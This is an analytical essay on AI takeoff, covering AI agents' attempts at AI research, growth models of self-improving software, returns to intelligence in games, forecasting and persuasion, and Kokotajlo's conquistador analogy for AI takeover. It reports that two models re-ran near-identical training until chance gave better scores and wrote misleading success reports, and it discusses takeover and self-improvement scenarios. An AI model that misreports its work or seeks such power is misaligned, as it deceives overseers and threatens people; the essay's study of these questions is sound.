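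AI agents have already beaten human experts at some of the easily checked parts of AI research, including the design of faster training runs for small language models. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that made one piece of code in AlphaFold run over 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task said the AI's strategy resembled those of the best humans, "but executed better". People have so far made some of the deeper contributions. For example, Muon, a training method that people developed through original research, cut the time by 21% in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

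In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of research that depend on judgement. They took the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credits for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

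The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed much the same research directions as the human authors, but then abandoned good ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times, never accepted one, and identified many of the flaws that the graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also spent less than half of the budget for running the model and stopped hours before the time limit.

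Running more copies of the agent would not obviously have helped, because experts would have had to read thousands of weak papers to find a good one. The experiment covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A second attempt at one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

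*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more objectively scored test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave each model up to 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, then compared the result with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

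GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when adjusted for time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which Owen and Bye count as a failure to improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote misleading reports of their success. A person would therefore have to check everything, so a developer couldn't save time by accepting the models' results as reported.

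Newer models, which had probably learned about the human method during training, did better but still didn't match it. This suggests that coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. However, the test used only one invention, and a successful published method is a demanding standard that most human researchers given the same task would probably also fail to match.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, a November 2026 report from Newsroom America, describes a similar contrast. In METR's original tests, the length of tasks that leading models could complete had been doubling every four months. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful.

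### When better software speeds up its own improvement

AI research is a special case because its output is better AI, which can then do more research. A simple model shows when this process accelerates. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. If S doubles, a developer can run twice as many equally able AI researchers on the same chips. Economists often model the growth of a technology like this:

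- growth rate of S = E^λ × S^(−β)

Here E is research effort. The exponent λ is usually less than 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas.

While people do the research, E depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises in proportion to S, so S can replace E:

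- growth rate of S = S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β)

Forecasters usually compare λ and β as a ratio, r = λ/β. If r is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and if r is less than 1, each improvement takes longer than the last. Doubling research effort speeds up progress at first, and r is the number of times software can then double before progress slows to its earlier pace.

Suppose λ is 0.7. If β is 1, r is 0.7, and each doubling of software takes 23% longer than the one before. If β is 0.5, r is 1.4, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before.

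| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 39 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| Time until software is 32 times as good | 47 months | 30 months | 23 months |
| Time until it is about 1,000 times as good | 15 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

At r = 1.4, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in less than four years. That can't happen, because a chip can do only a limited amount of useful work. r would have to fall as software approached that limit.

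Progress keeps accelerating only if r exceeds 1, but a lower r doesn't rule out a burst of rapid progress. Suppose automation suddenly multiplied research effort by 1,000. With λ at 0.7, software would at first improve about 126 times as fast. At r = 0.7, progress would then slow, but software would have to become ten million times as good before progress fell back to its original pace. The size of the initial jump depends on how much research effort automation adds.

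### Estimates of r and the need for computing power

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort to improve it has grown. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program, and about 1.4 for computer vision. In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden give a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that extends well below and well above the threshold. The number of researchers doesn't measure how good they are, and software efficiency is difficult to define.

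A more basic problem is that AI companies bought chips while they were hiring researchers. If some past progress came from running more experiments on those chips, these estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. Suppose research effort combines thinking and computing power, and thinking accounts for 60% of the effect. With the number of chips fixed, an apparent r of 1.4 becomes 0.6 × 1.4, or 0.84. This is below 1, so progress slows down instead of accelerating.

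Even this may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If AI researchers need a certain amount of computing power to test each idea, a million of them could be left waiting for the same chips. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that automating the researchers would achieve less than many forecasters expect, because AI research depends on inputs other than thinking, including computing power for experiments.

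In a reply to this kind of argument, written for Forethought the same year, Davidson argued that better researchers can choose more informative experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the hopeless ones early. He added that as software improves, a given kind of experiment needs less computing power, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. He doubted that economists' estimates of how easily workers can replace machines, which mostly come from ordinary industries, apply to researchers who can redesign their own work.

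The available data don't settle how easily researchers can replace computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated this using figures on staff and computing power from four AI companies. In their basic version, researchers could replace computing power quite easily. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the two could hardly replace each other. The forecast therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and a few companies' past spending is weak evidence about that. The small models in Epoch AI's invention test don't provide better evidence, because the agents there failed for lack of good methods before they ran short of chips.

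In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add that new bottlenecks may appear once AI removes the present ones. For example, few people recognised how much energy supply would matter before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Both are well-known sceptics about explosive AI progress and acknowledge that this could influence their research.

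### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access to its internal data in 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's part in the research and observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

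Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. However, a small public experiment supports the same conclusion. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The task had a clear score, and AI does best at research of that kind.

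Agents can make research twice as fast even if they fail at open-ended research on their own. By Amdahl's law, if engineering used to take half of a project's time and agents now do it almost instantly, the project takes half as long. People still choose the questions and recognise the dead ends, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly. Progress should level off at about twice its old pace unless agents also learn to make these judgements, in which case the speed of research would depend on r and on the supply of chips.

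Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation of the trend puts full automation less than a year away. The doubling can't confirm this, because it doesn't provide an estimate of r. Human researchers were still doing part of the work, and the equation for S describes only what happens after they stop.

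## Intelligence in games, forecasting, persuasion and political power

Chess players, political candidates and generals face opponents who are trying to defeat them, unlike people who study theorems or cells. Luck can also settle these contests, however well either side thinks. Games are the easiest place to measure how much extra ability still helps, because players leave a long record of wins and losses.

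### Ratings and game engines

The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess that turns past results into a number. If a player's rating is d points higher than her opponent's, her expected score is:

- 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so a score of 0.76 over 100 games could mean 76 wins, or 60 wins and 32 draws. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical version of the game in which a coin toss decides half of all games.

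| Rating lead | Expected score | Expected score if a coin decides half the games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The first 200 points add 0.26 to the score, but going from 400 to 800 adds only 0.08, because the score can't exceed 1. Someone who watched a champion play only beginners might conclude that more skill no longer helped her, although it would still decide her games against other champions. With the coin toss, her score can't exceed 0.75, however skilled she is. But small advantages add up when a contest is repeated. A player who wins 55% of rounds has an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds.

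Ratings are calculated only from results, so the formula can't show how much intelligence it takes to gain a point. The history of game-playing programs does show how far play could improve beyond the best humans. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) recounts that the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. Garry Kasparov beat 32 chess computers at once in 1985, beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. He then argued for two decades that a human and a computer playing together would beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, the human no longer improved the team's play.

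In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses pawns to measure the gap between computers and humans at chess. When computers first overtook the world champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back ahead. It now takes 2.4 pawns. Alexander estimates that a three-pawn handicap is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

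In Go, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. The next year DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself and beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to none. With a lead of less than about 600 rating points, AlphaGo Zero would have had less than a 5% chance of winning all 100 games. Professionals had studied Go for centuries and were still far from the best possible play.

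These programs had unusually good conditions for turning ability into wins. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. The two sides also start with nearly equal forces. When forces are too unequal, ability can be useless. For example, no chess player can win with only a king. A highly rated program can also still have weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go engine by using a flaw that another program had found.

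### Forecasting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that many real-world tasks reward extra intelligence as much as chess does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit in both. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes tasks limited by computation, such as chess, from those limited by the nature of the task or by missing knowledge, such as medical research. More intelligence would help greatly only with the first kind.

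Forecasting now provides a fairly direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with records of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

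Some ForecastBench questions come from data series such as share prices, where a computer can look up how often something has happened before. Others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and more often need judgement about something new. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, the first AI system to do so.

The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems' answers to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that this compares improving machines with people at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the Institute also lists the same weakness.

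Results on the forecasting site Metaculus are less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the lead the site's professional forecasters held over bots did not shrink between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, and that the professionals were still ahead of individual bots afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a more recent contest in which people took the first two places and an AI system came third.

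Improving on the market's own price is a harder test. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous Dominus examined the 527 human and AI forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough finished market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given. None beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Correcting for 527 comparisons could easily hide a small advantage, but the result fits the view that one more clever forecaster has little to add when many people with money at stake have already pooled what they know.

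These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of parity, but they don't confirm that there is a limit near the human level. Chess computers were also at about parity with Kasparov in 1996, and they later became much stronger than human players.

Alexander tried to estimate how much more accurate forecasting could become, in response to Daniel Reeves, who had coauthored a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of American football and film revenues by only 3 to 6%. Alexander replied that sports leagues try hard to make matches difficult to predict. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% gives 0.25. In the football data, good forecasters improved on that kind of guessing by about 0.04. On Metaculus questions, which were mostly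 about world politics, the improvement was 0.13.

He then supposed that AI's eventual lead over people would match various earlier advances, such as that of chess programs over grandmasters. On that assumption, if a prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, the best possible AI forecaster would on average have given it between 54% and 62%, depending on the comparison. He calls these rough guesses and puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%.

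The lower figure is more impressive than it looks. Suppose a forecaster faces many questions that the market puts at 50%, and she answers 64% to half of them and 36% to the rest. If her probabilities are accurate, the average probability she gives to events that do happen is 64% × 64% + 36% × 36%, or about 54%. But she picks the right side 64% of the time, and at even odds she would make an average profit of 28 pence per pound bet. An advantage that is hard to see in one forecast could make someone rich over a thousand. It would let her control events only where she could act on what she knew, as a government with grain to ship can act on a forecast of famine.

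### Persuasion

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. The human debaters were ordinary online volunteers, so the study left open whether a skilled human would have been more persuasive than GPT-4.

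Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI system or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, professional fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

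The table gives each group's effect on agreement, compared with a conversation about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

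Coached champion debaters scored 5 points higher on persuasion than untrained volunteers, and AI scored about 4 points higher than the champions. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as AI's. The coached debaters had practised against the AI system that beat them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

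The AI system's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The average number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups. Accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

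A person who read and typed six times as fast might therefore have matched AI without reasoning any better. But an AI system limited to short messages was still as persuasive as world-class debaters, so it was hardly using volume to make up for poor arguments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models, also suggests that general intelligence is not the main source of AI's persuasiveness. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. The researchers concluded that both were likely to matter more than making models larger.

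The effects also faded. At the 2026 study's follow-up 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. AI kept a lead, but one conversation left most people roughly where they had started. A campaign would have to talk to them repeatedly, and few voters will spend 14 minutes reading political messages without being paid.

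A final experiment measured actions instead of opinions. Participants talked to an AI system or to fundraisers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

The claim that trained people are near the limit of persuasion now looks wrong for typed conversations. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covered only persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving a few pence to a children's charity is not against anyone's interests in that sense, and people might resist much more strongly if they stood to lose their savings or jobs.

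### Ability among executives and politicians

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. He points out that physicists, despite their intelligence, do not run the world. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept his government as legitimate, and no amount of reasoning would give a private citizen the same power.

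The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a related doubt in his 2015 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had argued that the gap between a superintelligent machine and people would be more like the gap between people and much simpler animals than the gap between a genius and an average person. Davis asked what would follow if it were instead like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

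In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the conscription tests of more than a million Swedish men to study those who later became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, which is about one standard deviation above average and close to the figure for top earners in Finland and Norway. He was in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, height and non-cognitive traits such as emotional stability. Managers who had a better combination than he did but never ran a large company outnumbered the chief executives of large companies by more than a hundred to one.

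*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish politicians scored higher on cognitive tests than the population they represented, and that members of parliament scored higher than local councillors. Politicians also scored higher than their own brothers, so family background can't explain the whole difference.

Ability therefore helps people reach powerful positions but is far from decisive. The usual reply is that people differ too little in ability for such data to show what a much larger difference would do. A calculation like the earlier one about inventors shows how this could be true. Suppose that one man in 5,000 runs a large company and that success in business correlates with ability at 0.25. The average chief executive would then be 0.95 standard deviations above the mean in ability, about what the Swedish records show. A man of average ability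 would have about a 1 in 7,800 chance of reaching the top, and a man three standard deviations above average about 1 in 500. If the same relationship held at ten standard deviations, the chance would be 1 in 7.

Nobody has ever been ten standard deviations above average, so the last figure depends on the assumption that the trend continues unchanged. The trend might steepen if a sufficiently able candidate could find ways around every obstacle, or flatten if boards distrusted someone they couldn't understand. The Swedish data fit either possibility, and rule out only the simple argument that, because the cleverest people aren't in charge, intelligence can't bring much power.

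*AI is not normal technology* adds that powerful people do use extreme intelligence, by hiring physicists. Intelligence is therefore valuable to people who already have authority, but the example also supports Patel's point, since the physicist works for the president. An AI system that advised a government would be in the physicist's position unless people gave it authority of its own.

Patel also distinguishes the power intelligence gives an individual from the power it gives a society, an instance of the difference between private and social returns. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many engineers like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects companies full of AI workers to outcompete others in ordinary ways, which he considers more likely than a single system outwitting everyone. One reader replied that the distinction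 is weaker for AI, because a system that can copy itself and share what it learns is already a group.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that an AI system might gain enormous power from a small start, as these three men did.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. He won over peoples who resented Aztec rule and took the emperor hostage. He lost the capital to a revolt, then returned in 1521 and captured it with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor at a meeting and ruled through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured strategic ports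 around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, although some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes take over large regions with technology and cunning that are only somewhat better than its opponents'. He doubts that technology alone was enough, because 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would probably not have conquered Mexico. The Spanish and Portuguese were also good at judging whom to ally with and when they could break their word. He attributes this skill to long experience with unfamiliar peoples, which meant that Pizarro, for example, could copy Cortés.

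The most serious rival explanation is disease. Commenting on the AI Impacts post, Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox had devastated the American empires. In Peru it arrived before Pizarro, killed the emperor and his heir, and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, the Spaniards would still have been hopelessly outnumbered, and that disease didn't help Afonso. Barnett thought a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power, because it can no longer organise itself. Kokotajlo's reply is stronger for Mexico, where Cortés made his main alliance before smallpox struck. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three histories.

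Historians give local allies more credit than either of them did. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2004) says that many native people saw the conquest as a civil war among themselves in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part. Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* (2018) argues that before industrialisation Europeans expanded by finding local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful states they could not beat. If so, Afonso's control of ports is less surprising, because he could hold a harbour without threatening the empire behind it.

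Restall thinks weapons mattered. Guns were few, slow and often too damp to fire, but a steel sword let a Spaniard fight for hours with only light wounds. He names disease, native disunity and steel as the main causes of the Spanish conquests, and believes that if any one of them had been missing, Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed.

Kokotajlo also wrote that the conquistadors had few failed conquests, but Restall says failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, and mentions early attempts on Yucatán and a disastrous journey into Amazonia. Kokotajlo knew of perhaps a dozen parties that wandered and starved, but didn't count them as failed conquests because they had found no empire to attack. If 20 expeditions each had a 10% chance of success, two would succeed on average, and looking only at those two would make their leaders seem like geniuses.

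In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next. A force of 500 that doubles with each victory needs eight victories to pass 100,000. If one defeat ends the sequence, the rating formula shows how ability affects the chance of winning all eight.

| Rating lead | Chance of winning once | Eight times in a row | Eight times in a row if a coin decides half the contests |
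|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 76% | 11% | 2% |
| 400 | 91% | 47% | 6% |
| 800 | 99% | 92% | 9% |

Going from 400 to 800 points adds only 8 percentage points to the chance of winning once, but 45 to the chance of winning eight times in a row. Extra ability that seems to add little in a single contest can therefore matter a great deal when power grows from one victory to the next. Luck matters just as much, since even the best player imaginable would fail to win all eight nine times in ten if coin flips decided half the contests. Real conquerors, however, could survive some defeats, as Cortés did when he lost the capital.

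The conquests are good evidence that a force with very few resources can gain a great many, but they reveal little about the effects of intelligence, because there is no reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. The two sides differed in weapons, immunity, allies and experience. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might do for an AI system what experience did for Cortés. Franklin's officers, who lacked the Netsilik's knowledge of how to live off the land, died despite their intelligence. But Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, and within months he had learned enough about its politics to find the allies he needed.

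## Where arguments about AI takeoff substitute one payoff for the other

Kokotajlo used what experience did for Cortés as evidence of what intelligence might do for an AI system. People who use human evolution to argue about AI takeoff often make a similar substitution, starting with evidence about children, brains or personal success and ending with a forecast about discoveries and power. This can be reasonable if some assumption connects the two, but they often leave that assumption unstated.

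### Would selection have gone further?

A common version of the argument from stopping starts from the premise that humans dominate other animals almost entirely because of their intelligence. Selection must therefore have favoured intelligence strongly until more of it brought no further benefit. Returns should then diminish near the human level, and an AI system that passed that level would gain little.

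But human dominance is a social return, and selection within a group acts on private returns. As with the fish trap, people can free-ride on a neighbour's cleverness, so selection can stop raising intelligence even though more of it would still benefit everyone.

People who make this argument usually add that evolution made humans as intelligent as was worthwhile, given how much energy a brain uses and how narrow the birth canal is. This point weakens their conclusion, because neither limit applies to AI.

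In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, suggested another sign of a limit. He thought it might be no coincidence that people with very high IQs are more likely to have certain mental illnesses. Yudkowsky replied for his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He would expect unusually clever chimpanzees to have more neurological disorders too, because any organ is more likely to fail outside the range that selection shaped it for. That would not show that chimpanzees were close to the highest possible intelligence.

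Whether returns seem to diminish also depends on the task. If a thinker gets each step of a plan right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the plan, then an n-step plan succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Three-step hunt succeeds | Hundred-step proof is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 97% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 90% |

Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy adds less than 3 percentage points to the hunter's chance of success, but 54 to the mathematician's. Someone who had studied only hunts would conclude that improving accuracy beyond 99% hardly helps. Real mathematicians check their work, so a mistake rarely ruins everything. But long chains of reasoning are much more common in engineering than in hunting, so extra ability could keep helping engineers well past the level where it stopped helping foragers.

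### From hominid brains to self-improving researchers

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky illustrates the condition for it with the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the average had been below 1, the reaction would have died out. Similarly, an intelligence explosion would require each improvement to an AI system to lead to more than one further improvement of the same size. The parameter r sets a comparable threshold in models of AI research.

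Yudkowsky's first evidence that AI could cross this threshold comes from hominids. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, he would expect evolution to have slowed down. But getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from australopiths to *Homo erectus*. He concludes that if improving hominid intelligence brought significant fitness returns, researchers who improve their own intelligence "ought to go FOOM", his term for extremely fast self-improvement.

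A formula helps show why he expects this. Let X be the total effort put into improving a mind so far, and suppose the mind's ability is Xᵖ. Natural selection supplies effort from outside at a steady rate, say one unit per period. A mind that improves itself supplies effort at a rate equal to its ability, so that rate rises as the mind improves. In the table, both minds start with an ability of 1.

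| How ability depends on effort | Ability after 5 periods of steady outside effort | Ability after 5 periods of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of effort (p = 0.5) | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Proportional to effort (p = 1) | 6 | 148 |
| Faster than effort (p = 1.5) | 15 | infinite within 2 periods |

Yudkowsky thinks hominid evolution looked like the middle row or slightly better. If he is right and the same relationship holds for AI, self-improvement would be explosive. In the top row, where returns diminish strongly, a self-improving mind gains ability only at a constant rate.

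The vertical scale of Yudkowsky's graph should be ability, but selection responds to fitness. He tries to connect the two through the mathematics of mutations. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has roughly a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does, that takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a tenth of that advantage, it would be a tenth as likely to spread and take ten times as long. He reasons that since hominid brains kept evolving, the mutations that improved them can't have had tiny advantages.

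This calculation sets a minimum for the fitness gained from each mutation, but not for the ability gained. Suppose an early mutation makes a hominid 10% better at planning, which raises her fitness by 1%. Much later, her descendants compete mainly with one another, and being just 1% better at planning also raises fitness by 1%. The two mutations spread equally fast, although the later one adds a tenth as much ability.

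Yudkowsky recognises this possibility. If hominids preferred whichever mate seemed slightly cleverer than the rest, small gains in ability would have brought outsized gains in fitness. He says we should then expect less from a machine working on protein folding, which gets no extra benefit from being slightly better than a rival. He also says that selection on brains probably grew stronger over time, in which case hominids gained less ability from each unit of selection than the dates alone suggest. Still, he thinks it takes a baroque reading of the record to find diminishing returns in it. Stone tools make such a reading easier than he implies, since the number of steps in making one hardly rose during the first 1.4 million years of sustained brain growth.

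Beyond the point that larger brains were worth having while they grew, the fitness evidence shows only that there was no impassable barrier between an australopith's mind and ours. Yudkowsky's own distinction between cognitive and fitness returns implies the same limit. His forecast depends more on his other premises, which have nothing to do with how many children a clever hominid raised:

- Human minds seem far from the best possible design. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, despite having a brain with about 100 trillion connections.
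- Engineers can reach designs that evolution almost never finds. Animals have no wheels, partly because half a wheel is no use to them.
- The difficulty of building a mind has no known reason to rise sharply just after the human level.
- An AI system could improve its own code or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Short delays matter because gains compound. Yudkowsky compares an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by 0.1% an hour. If the second could keep up that pace, it would grow more than 6,000-fold in a year.

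These premises concern the cognitive return. Yudkowsky supposes that a very able machine becomes powerful by solving protein folding, or doing something cleverer, then ordering custom proteins from a laboratory and using them to build molecular machinery. AlphaFold 2 has since learned to predict the shapes of proteins, and no such machinery followed. AlphaFold 2 can't plan or pursue a project, and designing a working molecular machine takes more than predicting shapes, so this doesn't refute Yudkowsky. But it does show that AI can solve a famous scientific problem without much immediate change in anyone's power.

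### Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee comparison

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that AI would transform the world gradually, because someone usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the best one. Human evolution looks like a counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains built on much the same plan as ours, yet their technology is far worse than ours.

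Christiano's answer, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, is that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology. Their success depended on other things, so evolution left unused some simple changes that would have made them much better at science or at accumulating culture. Once those abilities began to affect fitness, they could improve quickly. Similarly, if a breeder selected dogs for speed for a hundred generations and then switched to obedience, obedience might suddenly improve because the easy improvements would still be available. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve steadily.

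Part of his answer depends on the gap between social and private returns. Human intelligence has been extremely good for the fitness of groups, but evolution acted on individuals, who gained very little by passing on what they knew, so selection never optimized for human world domination.

According to *Changing selection pressures argument*, Richard Ngo gave Christiano's reply that name in 2020. Ngo, who wrote *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, tested it with two questions and gave each a rough probability of yes:

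- Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? (50%)
- Will people continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems? (30%)

If Christiano's reply required two yes answers and the questions were independent, it would have a 15% chance of being right. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He considered his numbers very uncertain and thought the questions covered only a small part of the subject.

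His doubts about the first question came from asking why chimpanzees have so little culture. He gave a 45% chance that the main reason was a lack of direct selection for cultural skills, as Christiano's reply requires. For example, a talent for language may bring little benefit to the first animal that has it, because a speaker needs a listener who trusts her. He gave a 40% chance that such skills are not very useful until a species has better general and social abilities, and a 15% chance that they are too complex to evolve before then. Under either of the last two explanations, AI might also improve abruptly once it had the necessary abilities, even if developers had been trying to make it useful all along.

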